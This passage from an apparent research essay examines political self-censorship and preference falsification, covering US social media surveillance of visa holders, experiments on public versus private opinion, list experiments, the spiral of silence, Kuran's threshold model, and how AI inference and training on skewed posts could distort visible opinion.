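The breach gave people a reason to fear theft and the Soros affair gave them a reason to dislike the company, but neither has much to do with inference. People may also have moved their conversations to other apps or grown bored with Facebook. The totals don't separate political likes from other likes, so they can't show whether people became quieter about politics. If anything, the rebound around the midterms suggests that politics still drew people in.

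### Screening visa holders in the United States

US immigration enforcement is a more recent case, and its penalties are severe. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* lists the events in order. In March 2025 the State Department launched "Catch and Revoke", the visa programme described earlier, to cancel the visas of students involved in what it called "pro-Hamas" activity. Later that month it told consular officers to review the social media of all student visa applicants. In April, ICE gave the data company Palantir $30 million to build a platform called ImmigrationOS. In September, the State Department told consular officers to take "appropriate action" over noncitizens' remarks about the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist.

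The U.S. government has said repeatedly that it uses AI to continuously vet every visa holder, but the exact tools are unknown, according to The Intercept (2025). More is public about ICE. Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) describes the agency's contract with Zignal Labs for AI-powered monitoring and its plan for round-the-clock surveillance. Under that plan, contractors would match public posts with data from commercial brokers and write files on individuals, sometimes within 30 minutes. Nicole Bennett, the researcher who wrote the article, warns that the friends and relatives of someone who is flagged can come under scrutiny too.

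On October 16, 2025, the United Automobile Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers sued the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. The unions argue that the government is searching for viewpoints it dislikes and punishing them, in breach of the First Amendment.

In March 2026 the government argued that the unions had no standing to sue, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. In a filing that May, the U.S. government (2026) added that the order the unions wanted would interfere with the administration of immigration law. On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the suit, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), which helps represent the unions. The ruling doesn't establish that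 the programme works as the unions allege or that it silenced anyone.

### What union members said they did

The evidence that people said less comes from the unions' surveys of their own members. The Intercept reports that of the 770 UAW respondents who had heard about the surveillance, 61% said they had changed their behaviour because of it. Among noncitizens the figure was 84%. According to EFF, over 30% of the respondents to the CWA's survey who knew about the programme had changed their social media activity, and over 40% of the noncitizens had.

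Members described not posting, not sharing union content, and deleting old posts or entire accounts. They most often became careful about criticizing the Trump administration and its policies. Offline, some avoided publicly identifying with their union or attended fewer rallies, and one person decided not to report a wage theft claim.

These figures are far larger than the effects of a few percentage points in experiments, as one would expect when noncitizens risk deportation and participants in a Swiss survey risk nothing. But the percentages leave out anyone who hadn't heard of the programme, and members who had been frightened were probably more likely to answer. The unions were also gathering evidence for a lawsuit. Respondents reported their own behaviour, and nobody checked it against their online accounts. The UAW figure is about twice the CWA's, which may reflect how many graduate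 students the UAW represents or how each union asked the question.

Some citizens apparently changed their behaviour too. Among the UAW respondents, 84% of noncitizens and 61% of everyone had become more careful, so noncitizens would have to make up about 73% of the respondents if no citizens had done so. If noncitizens made up half, 38% of the citizens had also become more careful. Citizens can't lose a visa, but they may have been protecting relatives and colleagues, or feared that the government would go further.

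### Fear of being quoted

Most of what the members described is a response to being watched. In the amended complaint, EFF (2026) and its fellow lawyers define the programme as surveillance of "expressive activity documented online", meaning things people have said. Femia (2026), one of EFF's lawyers, likewise writes in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* that noncitizens have to choose between speaking freely and protecting their immigration status. That choice exists only if silence protects them. Someone who believed the government could infer their politics from their other activity would have less reason to delete a post about the president.

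The known punishments also fit the version of the illustration in which a statement brings a much heavier penalty than a model's guess about someone's beliefs. In October 2025 the administration publicised that it had revoked six people's visas over what they had said about Kirk, as EFF noted that month. An official who can point to a remark doesn't need a model's estimate of what the speaker believes.

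That could change, because the programme's targets include "attitudes" that the administration considers hostile to the country's citizens, culture or institutions. People can hold attitudes without expressing them, so attribute inference would be useful to officials looking for them, and consular officers rarely have to prove anything in court when they refuse a visa. If applicants came to think that officers acted on estimates, their situation would move closer to the case where hiding is worth only 1.5.

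Some of the members' other reactions look more like spreading caution. Someone who stops sharing union content or avoids being seen as a union member is removing clues that could suggest which side they are on, rather than withholding criticism of the president. The same goes for the person who dropped a wage theft claim. But the members may have been afraid of something simpler, such as coming to an official's attention for any reason. Deleting an account is also the easiest way to get rid of ten years of old posts.

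Instead of staying silent, people can restrict who sees their posts, as Mak and colleagues found among the more fearful Facebook users in Hong Kong. The US authorities may have removed this option for people reapplying for visas, who must make their profiles public, according to the unions' claim in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case. If so, they can only leave a post up, remove it or never write it.

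### Separating inference from watching

None of these studies isolates inference as a cause of political silence. Wang and colleagues told people about inference but didn't observe any posting. Yu and colleagues observed posting but kept the profiling secret until it was over, which was right for their purpose but meant they couldn't test whether knowing about it changed what people posted. The union members were reacting to a programme that punished statements, and Facebook's users could have been reacting to any of several scandals. None of the four user studies looked for people who had become more outspoken because they thought hiding was futile, so that prediction remains untested.

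An experiment could separate the two causes by telling people, before they post, how software will assess them. One group of users on a simulated platform would get no message. Another would learn that software was looking for political statements in their posts. A third would learn that software was estimating their politics from everything they did on the site, including likes and follows. The third group would also expect to be watched, since inference requires data, so the useful comparison is between the second and third groups. The researchers would count political posts, other posts and likes, and compare what people posted with the views they had given in a confidential survey.

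If caution spreads beyond politics, people in the third group should post less about cars and recipes and like fewer things than people in the second. If hiding their views no longer helps, they should post more about politics and state their real views more often. If people are unaware of the implications or resigned to them, the two groups should behave alike.

The estimate would also need a consequence, or participants would have no reason to hide their views. For example, the researchers could tell participants that a stranger with opposing views will see the software's estimate of their politics and then decide how to divide some money with them. To test whether people need a quotable statement before they punish someone, the researchers could show some strangers the posts and others only the estimate.

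Such an experiment would have to be large. Monitoring reminders have shifted behaviour by about 0.05 to 0.15 standard deviations, and the extra effect of inference may well be no bigger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, six times as many as in all of *The Neighborhood*.

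## Do people also state views they do not hold?

People do state views they do not hold, though the shifts researchers have measured are mostly small. Americans report slightly less conservative opinions on race or gender when they learn that others may read them, and people under authoritarian governments claim to support those governments more often than indirect methods suggest they do. In all of this evidence, participants thought that somebody might hear or read their answers, not that a machine might guess their beliefs.

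Misstated views are harder to detect than silence, which researchers can measure by counting refused questions, such as those in Karpa's survey in Kazakhstan. When the nurse tells the town meeting that the coal plant should stay open, she sounds just like a neighbour who means it. To detect the misstatement, a researcher would have to compare her words with her private preference, which nobody else can see.

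Researchers therefore use a stand-in for the private preference, such as a confidential answer from the same person, the answers of a similar group that expected privacy, the way people say they talk to a close friend, or a count that hides each person's answer. If people are guarded there too, the measured gap between public and private views will usually be too small.

### Asking the same people in private and in company

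In *Political Chameleons*, Carlson and Settle (2016) gave American political science students an online survey with 14 political questions, on subjects such as the minimum wage and power plant emissions. Three days later, each student joined a "focus group" with two other people, who secretly worked for the researchers and followed scripts in which they disagreed with the student on ten of the questions. Three days after that, the students got the same questions in another online survey.

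Some students, chosen at random, always answered after the two actors, and the rest always answered before them. Carlson and Settle counted only answers that crossed the midpoint of the scale, so a student who had strongly favoured a higher minimum wage counted if they opposed it in the room, but not if they merely favoured it.

Students who answered last crossed over on an average of 2.2 of the ten questions, compared with 1.4 for those who answered first. Some of them may have found the actors persuasive, so Carlson and Settle also used a stricter measure that counted a crossover only if the student's final survey answer matched the original one. The averages were then about 1.0 and 0.7. This difference was not statistically significant in a standard test (p = 0.105), although when the researchers randomly reshuffled the groups 10,000 times, only 3% of the shuffles produced a larger one.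 Only 46 students had completed all three stages.

More than half of the students who answered first also met the stricter standard at least once, even though they hadn't yet heard the others' views on the question. They may have worked out the actors' politics from earlier answers, but they were no more likely to cross over late in the session than early on. Unstable answers probably explain much of the crossing over. Three of the ten questions offered only two options, so any change of answer on those counted as crossing over. The gap between the groups, which is less than one question in ten, is therefore a better guide to conformity than the share of students who ever conformed.

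The design depends on students answering the online surveys honestly. The students who went first may have softened their answers too, because they were in a room with two people who kept disagreeing with them.

### Telling people that others may read their answers

Another approach is to question two groups once each and tell only one that its answers may become public. Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, did this in one of two online experiments, which had 3,152 American participants in total. People rated their agreement with two statements, that trans women should be allowed to compete in women's sports and that many people are too sensitive about race. The researchers also asked for permission to post each person's answer, with their name, on a public Twitter page.

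Participants who knew about possible publication while giving their opinions reported views 0.051 further left on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to three in ten people moving one point on the seven-point scale they used. The effect came from the second statement, where the shift was 0.073. They had rated the first statement before they learned about publication, and the shift there was small enough to be chance. They could go back and change that answer, but only six did.

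This result is fairly fragile. The group that knew about publication and hadn't read anything about online backlash had only 136 people, and the shift was statistically significant only after Morales and Samahita adjusted for characteristics such as age and political leaning. Independents accounted for most of the shift.

Some participants also read a warning about "cancel culture", including that people could lose their jobs over their posts. The warning's effects were weak and could be due to chance. Stated views moved 0.028 to the left, and willingness to publish fell by about two percentage points from a base of 24%. Most participants had probably already heard plenty about cancel culture. Among people who had read the warning, knowing about publication no longer moved opinions to the left. Morales and Samahita suggest that the warning made free speech seem more important to people who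 were already thinking about an audience, so some of them resisted the pressure.

Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, with statements on subjects such as Confederate statues, preferred pronouns and reparations for slavery. Braghieri promised one group anonymity and hinted to the other that fellow students might see their answers alongside their names. The second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the end of the scale that students considered more acceptable on campus, a larger shift than the 0.145 in Morales and Samahita's experiment.

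Moderate and conservative students shifted more than liberal students. The difference in opinion between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public, so someone listening to campus debate would have underestimated how much students disagreed. The published article, Braghieri (2024), again found that private and public attitudes differed. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, reports that the article covered a second campus, in San Diego, and that the shift was larger among independents and Republicans than among Democrats.

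Both experiments assume that the private group was candid. To make this more likely, Braghieri (2023), in *PC 3*, the plan for a 2023 experiment, promised the private group that no one, "not even the research team", would match up their individual answers. Morales and Samahita's comparison group had no such promise, so some of its members may have shaded their answers for the researchers, which would make the true effect of an audience larger than measured. Comparing groups also shows only that the average moved, not which individuals misstated their views.

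### When listeners can see through it

Listeners can sometimes correct for misstatement. If every student adds two points to their real level of agreement, a listener who knows this can subtract two to find the real level. But if half the students add two points and the other half add nothing, a student who says 8 may privately be at 8 or at 6, and the listener can't tell which.

Braghieri builds this into a model in which a speaker chooses a statement that maximises

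payoff = σ × s × r × (the view the audience attributes to the speaker) − the cost of misstating

Here σ is how much the speaker cares about their image, s is how sensitive the topic is, and r is the share of the audience that will learn what they said. Higher numbers stand for more socially acceptable views. The cost term is the discomfort of saying something untrue, which grows with the distance from the speaker's real view. When s × r is small, everyone tells the truth. Above a certain level, some people state views that are more acceptable than their own. If people differ enough in σ, listeners can no longer work out everyone's real view.

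To measure the loss of information, Braghieri's 2021 paper used students' demographic characteristics and their choices in tasks with real rewards as observable signs of private opinion. The mutual information between these signs and students' answers, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was 25% to 50% lower for public answers than for private ones. Orlando gives the published range as 30% to 50%. Most of the other students asked to forecast the 2021 results also failed to identify political ideology as the main dividing line in who shaded their answers.

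Braghieri's model is easier to extend to AI than Kuran's because its speaker, unlike Kuran's falsifier, cares what the audience concludes she really thinks. If the audience also had a software estimate of her view, she would gain less by misstating it. Braghieri's experiments didn't include such an estimate, but they suggest that software trained only on public statements would have less to learn from than its designers might expect.

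### Which words people use with whom

Researchers can ask people about their vocabulary instead of their private views. In one American survey method, people see 20 political phrases, such as "systemic racism", "snowflake" and "big government", and say whether they would use each one with a particular person. For the baseline group, that person is a close friend who knows them very well. Other respondents answer about someone they have just met, or about the most liberal or most conservative person they talk to.

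A statistical model then gives each respondent two scores. The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a person would use a phrase are

(α − c) × γ + β

where α is the person's left-right position in vocabulary, γ is the phrase's political slant, c is a threshold for that phrase and β is the person's outspokenness. If someone avoids political phrases of every kind in some company, β falls, which indicates self-censorship. If they swap one side's phrases for the other's, α moves, which is closer to preference falsification.

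In surveys of about 1,400 people in 2021–23, respondents were much less outspoken when they imagined talking to a stranger instead of a close friend, but their vocabulary didn't shift left or right. When they imagined talking to the most liberal or most conservative person they knew, their vocabulary shifted toward that person's politics, mainly among liberals imagining a conservative and conservatives imagining a liberal. The surveys found no sign that conservatives hold back more than liberals. This seems to conflict with the campus results, but liberals are the majority on those campuses, so conservatives there spend more time among people who disagree with them.

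Imagined conversations are a weak substitute for real ones. When researchers compared some left-leaning Twitter users' scores from these conversations with their tweets, the correlations were only 0.29 for ideology and 0.16 for outspokenness. People can also change their vocabulary without misstating their views. A conservative who avoids "libtard" in front of a liberal colleague may just be polite, although one who adopts "systemic racism" concedes something about the facts. People may be guarded with close friends too. Among the students in Carlson and Settle's experiment who had felt pressure to hold certain political opinions, the vast majority said it came from friends, family and classmates.

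### Hiding an answer in a count

A list experiment lets people admit something without saying so directly. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) explains the method with a survey of Kenyans after the 2007 elections. The control group heard four harmless items, such as seeing politicians' posters nearby or reading the newspaper almost every day to follow the campaign, and said how many applied to them, but not which. A second group heard the same items plus "You received money from a party or politician", and a third heard the four items plus a statement that they had voted for a party or politician because of such money.

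| List | 1 item applied | 2 items | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 290 people | 235 | 72 | 25 | – | 1.73 |
| With "received money" | 235 people | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 | 1.93 |
| With "voted because of money" | 215 people | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 | 1.96 |

Since chance decided who heard which list, the extra item should account for any difference in the averages. By this estimate, about 20% of people had received money (1.93 − 1.73), and about 23% had voted because of it. When asked directly, about as many people said they had received money, but clearly fewer said they had voted because of it. Kenyans were apparently willing to say that a politician had paid them, but not that the payment had influenced their vote.

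Anyone who voted for a politician because of the money must also have received some, so the true share who did so can't be higher than the share who received money, despite the estimates of 23% and 20%. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, which easily accounts for the difference. List experiments are very imprecise because they ask only part of the sample about the sensitive item and mix those answers with answers about other items. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

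Because list experiments are less precise, a direct question may be more accurate even if some people lie. With 2,000 respondents, a list experiment gets closer to the truth on average only if the direct question's bias exceeds about 4 percentage points. Asking everyone two lists halves the variance, and researchers can reduce it further by choosing the harmless items carefully.

List experiments also depend on people counting honestly and on the extra item not changing how they count the others. The 12 Kenyans who said all five items on the "received money" list applied to them revealed that they had received money. Others may have foreseen this and lowered their count. The method also can't reveal what people won't admit to themselves.

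### How large the gaps usually are

Blair and colleagues gathered every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017 and compared the results with direct questions on the same subject. They analysed 264 experiments. A positive gap in this table means more people claimed the view or behaviour when asked directly than the list experiments implied.

| Subject | Average gap in percentage points | 95% interval | Experiments |
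|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian governments | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian governments | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Selling one's vote and similar exchanges | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Having voted | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |

Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no gap for prejudice, a result that does not fit well with the belief that Americans hide a lot of racism from pollsters. People may answer such questions honestly, or list experiments may not give them enough privacy to admit prejudice. The set of studies may also be skewed. Several scholars told the team that they had run list experiments, "not found anything" and never published them. If that happened often, the large gaps in the table are probably overestimates.

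People seem to misstate their views most often when asked whether they support their government. Blair and colleagues cite a poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, that put support for Vladimir Putin at 89%, and a 2012–13 survey in which 93% of Chinese respondents supported the central government. Respondents in both countries know which answer the government prefers, and they may fear that officials could see theirs.

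*Errata*, a list of corrections to the article, gives the average overstatement of support as 14.2 points, with the middle half of likely gaps between 4.5 and 23.9. If the same range applied to those polls, real support would be about 65% to 85% for Putin and about 69% to 89% for the Chinese government. These estimates are only a rough guide to either country, because the gap varied widely between studies. They suggest that fear alone could easily turn a solid majority into near unanimity, but that a typical gap wouldn't be big enough to hide a majority against either government.

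### Peers, employers and the state

According to Blair and colleagues, respondents misreport only if they have some person or organisation in mind, believe that it could learn their answer at least approximately, think they know which answer it prefers, and expect bad consequences from giving a different one.

In the American experiments, the audience participants had in mind was mostly their peers. Braghieri's students thought other students might see their names, and Carlson and Settle's students faced two strangers of about their own age. People's sense of what their peers accept can change quickly. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) found in *From Extreme to Mainstream* that Donald Trump's rise and victory made people more willing to express xenophobic views publicly. In Morales and Samahita's second experiment, some participants read that 60% or more of earlier participants had agreed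 to publish their views, and others read that 13% or fewer had. The first group was about 5 percentage points more willing to publish their own views.

There is less evidence that employers cause people to misstate their views. Morales and Samahita's warning about losing a job had little effect, although Republicans in their surveys worried more than others that they could lose work because of their politics. Only 14% of the students who told Carlson and Settle that they had felt political pressure named a boss, but students have less to fear from bosses than people with careers do. Blair and colleagues cite research in Russia suggesting that people who sold their vote may hide it because they fear retaliation from an employer.

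The gaps are largest in the studies of authoritarian governments, as one would expect if the state can impose the harshest penalties. But those studies differ from the American ones in country, topic and method, so the comparison doesn't prove that people lie more to a state than to their friends.

None of these experiments varied what AI could infer about the participants or whether the government monitored them. Karpa did vary a reminder of monitoring, but the clear result concerned refusals, which are a form of silence. Blair and colleagues' second condition suggests how inference might matter, since an audience only has to learn the answer approximately. A respondent who thinks that software could reconstruct her answer from the rest of the questionnaire might misreport it even in an anonymous survey, and adjust her other answers to match. One way to test this would be to add a group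 to Braghieri's design whose classmates would also see a software estimate of each student's real opinion.

### Misstated or changed

Suppose the nurse said in a confidential survey in March that the plant should close, and at the town meeting in April that it should stay open. She may have hidden her view at the meeting, or her brother may have changed her mind. Asking her again in private, as Carlson and Settle did with their students, helps show which happened.

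| Private answer in March | Public answer in April | Private answer in May | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Keep open | Close | She misstated her view in April |
| Close | Keep open | Keep open | She changed her mind, or no longer trusts the survey |
| Keep open | Keep open | Keep open | She means it, or has been hiding her view all along |

Even the top row can mislead, because she might have found the arguments at the meeting convincing and then gone back to her old view after a few days. Carlson and Settle's rule can also miss conformity, because it required the first and last survey answers to be identical. A student who chose 8 out of 10, then said 3 in the group and finally chose 7 didn't count as having conformed, though that looks very much like conformity.

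All of these methods also assume that people have a definite private view, which Blair and colleagues state as a condition of their model. Someone who has never thought about a subject may give one answer to a survey and another to a friend without misrepresenting anything, yet a researcher would still record a gap between private and public opinion. Random assignment helps because people with no firm view should be about equally common in both groups. But their answers may also shift most easily when someone else is listening.

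Pressure that lasts for years is even harder to detect. Suppose the nurse spent ten years saying that the plant should stay open and came to believe it, a kind of drift that Penney considers common. Her private and public answers would then match, so a list experiment would find no gap, and she would vote to keep the plant open even in a secret ballot.

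## How does concealment distort the picture of public opinion?

Concealment distorts the visible balance of opinion only when one side hides more than the other. In the town with the coal plant, where 60% of adults privately want it closed, the size of the distortion depends on the ratio between the two sides' rates of speaking:

visible odds of support = private odds × (share of supporters who speak ÷ share of opponents who speak)

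The private odds of support for the plant are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 40% of supporters and 80% of opponents speak, the visible odds are 0.75, so supporters make up 43% of those who speak. Supporters become a visible minority when they speak at less than two-thirds of their opponents' rate. Because the distortion depends on the ratio between the two rates, a town with a lively debate could give a less accurate picture of opinion than one where hardly anyone talks about the plant.

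Misstated views distort the picture more than silence does. If 600 of 1,000 adults support closing the plant and 100 of them stop talking, visible support falls from 60% to 56%. If those 100 instead claim to want the plant to stay open, it falls to 50%, because each of them is counted as an opponent rather than left out of the count.

### What the Kazakh answers imply

Karpa's survey in Kazakhstan, which reminded some respondents of government surveillance, allows a similar calculation with real answers. A pollster who left out everyone who preferred not to answer would have found these shares calling each thing justified:

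| Subject | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Protests for political change | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| Helping Russia avoid sanctions | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 36.7% | 39.9% |

On the protest question, refusals rose by about four points, but the balance of opinion hardly moved because people on both sides declined to answer. "Justified" fell by 2.5 points and "not justified" by 1.4. On the invasion question, "not justified" fell by 4.2 points while "justified" rose by 0.9, so the reminder made the war look slightly more popular. Critics of the war may have felt more at risk than its supporters.

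These figures come from arithmetic on the published shares, and Karpa did not test whether the balance of opinion changed. The evidence for each question is also weak, since the reminder's effect on refusals was not statistically significant for sanctions and only marginally significant for the invasion. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone would produce a shift as large as the one on the invasion more than one time in ten.

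The people who refused to answer without a reminder create much more uncertainty. In the control group, 32.3% said protest was justified, 39.1% said it was not, and 28.6% wouldn't say. If every refuser privately disapproved, true support would be 32.3%, and if every refuser approved, it would be 60.9%. Neither extreme is likely, and some refusers probably had no opinion. But we can't tell from the answers alone whether most Kazakhs think protest is justified.

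Pollsters often deal with missing answers by giving more weight to respondents from groups that answered less often. This works if young people refuse more often than old people, but it fails if young critics of the government refuse more often than young supporters, because critics are then underrepresented among the young respondents who get extra weight.

### The spiral of silence

The calculations so far treat each person's silence as a separate decision. In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that one person's silence encourages others to stay silent, which she called the spiral of silence. People fear isolation, so they keep track of which views seem to be gaining ground. They speak up when they think their side is gaining and hold back when they think it is losing. The side that seems to be gaining then looks stronger than it is, which discourages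 more of its opponents from speaking, though a hard core continues regardless.

In the town, the nurse might hear three neighbours defend the plant and nobody criticise it. She concludes that few people agree with her and keeps quiet, so the next person who wants the plant closed hears from one fewer ally.

Even a majority can fall silent if it comes to believe it is the minority. *Self-censorship and the 'spiral of silence'* (Gibson, 2025) describes how an aggressive minority can start this process by attacking people who state the majority's view. Gibson limits this claim to issues on which a determined minority can punish people for speaking.

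Noelle-Neumann developed the theory from the West German election of 1965. For months the two main parties were level in the polls, while more and more people expected one of them to win. In the final days, 3% to 4% of voters shifted towards the expected winner, and something similar happened in 1972. This suggests that people's beliefs about what others think can influence their choices, but it is poor evidence that fear of isolation keeps people silent, because voters cast their ballots in secret. They may just have wanted to back the winner.

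There is better evidence for the separate steps. *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind* (Gibson, 2025) describes a study by Carlson and Settle that asked people about hypothetical conversations. Of the factors they tested, expecting the other person to disagree had the most influence on whether people would withhold their true beliefs. In Stoycheff's first experiment, however, a reminder of surveillance had no detectable effect even on people who thought most Americans disagreed with them.

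A spiral also requires that people become quieter when they see others go quiet, and how far the silence spreads depends on how strongly they respond. Morales and Samahita's second experiment gives a rough estimate of that response. A gap of at least 47 points in the share of earlier participants who seemed willing to publish their views changed people's own willingness by about 5 points, roughly a tenth as much. At that rate, an initial 10-point fall in willingness to speak would cause a further fall of 1 point, then 0.1, for a total of about 11 points. For silence to keep spreading without levelling off, each fall would have to cause another at least as large.

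That estimate comes from strangers on the internet deciding whether to attach their names to an opinion. People probably care more about what their friends and colleagues do, so the response within a workplace or a small town could be much stronger. But someone who feels alone in a town can now find thousands of people online who agree.

### Ten people and a tipping point

Kuran's model shows how a small change can have a large effect when people respond strongly to one another. In his 1989 article on revolutions, Kuran imagines people choosing between publicly supporting the government and publicly supporting the opposition. Each choice brings a reputational reward, which grows with the number of people already on that side, and some satisfaction from integrity, which is greatest when the public choice matches the private one. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so people ignore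 that consideration. A person supports the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here S is the share of society the person expects to oppose the government publicly, with influential people counting for more. The person's private preference, x, runs from 0 for the government's position to 1 for the opposition's. F and f are the reputational rewards for supporting the opposition and the government, and N is the satisfaction from being true to one's private preference. As S rises, the reward for supporting the opposition grows and the reward for supporting the government shrinks, so each person has a threshold, the level of open opposition at which they would join in. The more a person privately prefers the opposition, the lower their threshold.

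In a well-known example of Kuran's, ten people each oppose the government openly only when the share of people already doing so reaches their threshold. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10%. The next two need to see 20%, so they and everyone after them stay quiet, and the government appears to have a single critic.

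Now suppose a minor grievance lowers one of the 20s to 10. That person joins the first, which brings open opposition to 20%. The other person with a threshold of 20 then joins, which makes 30%, and so on until everyone except the person with a threshold of 100 has joined. Nine people now openly oppose the government, although only one person's threshold changed.

Fear of attribute inference could raise thresholds, especially among people who now dissent in half-hidden ways, such as posting under a pseudonym, joking or liking someone else's post. If they thought software could connect these hints to their names, they might wait for more people to dissent before taking the risk. But people who expect software to identify them even if they stay silent have less reason to wait, so their thresholds would fall. The table shows what would happen if the first effect were stronger and fear added 10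 points to every threshold between 0 and 100.

| Situation | Thresholds (%) | Open opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Kuran's starting point | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| One 20 becomes 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| Same people, but with the added fear from the start | 0, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 1 |
| The second person then loses that fear | 0, 10, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 2 |
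| Everyone loses it | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |

An outsider sees one opponent in both the first and third rows and can't tell the two groups apart. Yet a small grievance would set off mass opposition in the first group, while the same kind of change in the third would produce only two opponents. Fear of inference would therefore make the government safer for a time. But because many people would have the same reason to be afraid, they could also all lose that fear at once, perhaps after a leaked report that the software didn't work.

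Average discontent doesn't reliably predict whether people will speak out. Ten people who would each speak as soon as one other person did are much more willing to speak than Kuran's ten, but they all stay silent if none of them will go first.

Kuran's historical cases show how badly even well-placed people can misjudge hidden opposition. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's great explosion. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell that year, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious". In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately told associates that the Shah would survive, while publicly predicting the opposite.

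These cases fit the theory, but they don't establish that most people had secretly opposed the regime for years. Some may have changed their minds during the crisis. Others had an incentive to claim afterwards that they had always opposed it, which would make private opposition before the revolution look larger than it was. Because nobody can observe thresholds directly, the model can explain why a revolution surprised everyone but can't predict when the next one will come.

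### More Americans feel less free to speak

The longest record of whether Americans feel able to speak openly began in 1954, towards the end of Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against suspected communists. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked people whether they felt "as free to speak your mind as you used to". Only 13% said they did not. According to the political scientist Gibson, the figure was 46% in 2020.

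Most of this rise came before current AI. *Americans Are Self-Censoring at Record Rates* puts the peak in 2015, when nearly half of Americans said they didn't feel free to speak their minds. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so AI that can guess a stranger's politics from a prompt can't by itself explain the trend. Older kinds of profiling and surveillance may have contributed, but another of the paper's findings counts against fear of the state as the main cause. Among people who believed the government might prohibit activities such as protest marches, 40% censored themselves, compared with 41% of those who believed it would not.

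Gibson and Sutherland's preferred explanation for the rise in self-censorship is affective polarisation, meaning dislike of people on the other political side. In *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, they found that self-censorship rose as polarisation did. But any two things that rise over the same decades will appear connected, and people who disliked the other side more were no more likely to hold back. Gibson found no such link in data from 1987 either. He infers that a polarised environment matters more than a person's own hostility, which is plausible but harder to test. An excerpt from the article on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, shows that the researchers also raised government surveillance of social media and email as a possible cause, and claimed little certainty about any of these explanations.

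Stouffer's question is a crude measure of silence. People answer it by comparing themselves with their own past, so someone who has always been afraid to speak could truthfully say they feel as free as ever. The answers also don't show what anyone is holding back. Gibson therefore compared answers to more detailed questions from 1987 and 2022 about speaking to five kinds of people, including family, friends and co-workers. In 1987, 72% of people felt free to express their views to all five, but in 2022 only 23.5% did. The 2022 survey counted any degree of worry as not feeling free and took place mostly online, whereas interviewers in 1987 asked yes-or-no questions face to face. Gibson thinks the change is too large for these differences to explain, though they probably account for part of it.

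The rise in self-censorship would distort the national balance of opinion only if it affected some views more than others. Gibson and Sutherland found that 39% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans censored themselves, and party hardly predicted reluctance to speak in Gibson's 2022 survey. However, Gibson reports that their 2023 article found more self-censorship among conservatives than among liberals. Even so, party politics alone gives little reason to think that one side is concealing its views much more than the other.

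Even if dissenters in both parties stay silent at the same rate, their silence can hide disagreement within each party. Suppose 70 of 100 Democrats favour a policy, 70 of 100 Republicans oppose it, and half of the dissenters in each party keep quiet. Each party then has 70 people voicing its majority position and 15 voicing the other, so it looks 82% united instead of 70%. Overall support still comes out correctly at half, but the country looks more polarised than it is.

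Other differences between speakers and non-speakers have reversed over time. In 1987 Black Americans were more reluctant to speak than white Americans. By 2022 about six in ten white Americans felt less free to speak than before, compared with fewer than half of Black Americans. Younger people had become more reluctant than older ones. Views that are common among young people may therefore look rarer than they are, although young people also post more. Gibson says his article could not address the consequences of self-censorship, and that the bias depends on how closely people's silence is related to their views.

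The pattern in Germany may be more one-sided. Gibson cites a study by Menzner and Traunmüller in which the share of Germans who felt they could express their political opinions freely fell from 83% in 1971 to 45% in 2021. People who identified with the AfD, a right-wing populist party, were more likely to feel unfree. But people can feel unfree and still say what they think, so this doesn't prove that AfD supporters speak up less than others.

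More recent American figures are higher, but they come from different questions. Calvert reports an August 2025 survey of 813 people for the Freedom Forum, in which 65% said they were afraid to speak freely. When asked about government punishment or retaliation, 27% said they were afraid to post controversial thoughts online. The survey included no question about whether AI contributed to these fears.

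### How AI could feed the distortion back

AI could worsen an existing distortion even if it did not cause the silence. Suppose half the town's supporters of closing the plant stop posting, and 43% of the remaining posts about it favour closure. A language model trained on those posts would learn that balance of opinion. If residents then used the model to draft posts for the town's forums, those posts might repeat the same balance, and a later model would learn from them.

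This loop could also delay a recovery. If everyone started speaking honestly again but half of the posts still came from a model that favoured closure 43% of the time, visible support would rise to only about 52%, not 60%. The real effect would probably be weaker because models learn from decades of text, most of it older than any recent silence, and developers adjust the models' political answers after initial training. For the same reasons, a chatbot's political leaning is not a reliable measure of public opinion.

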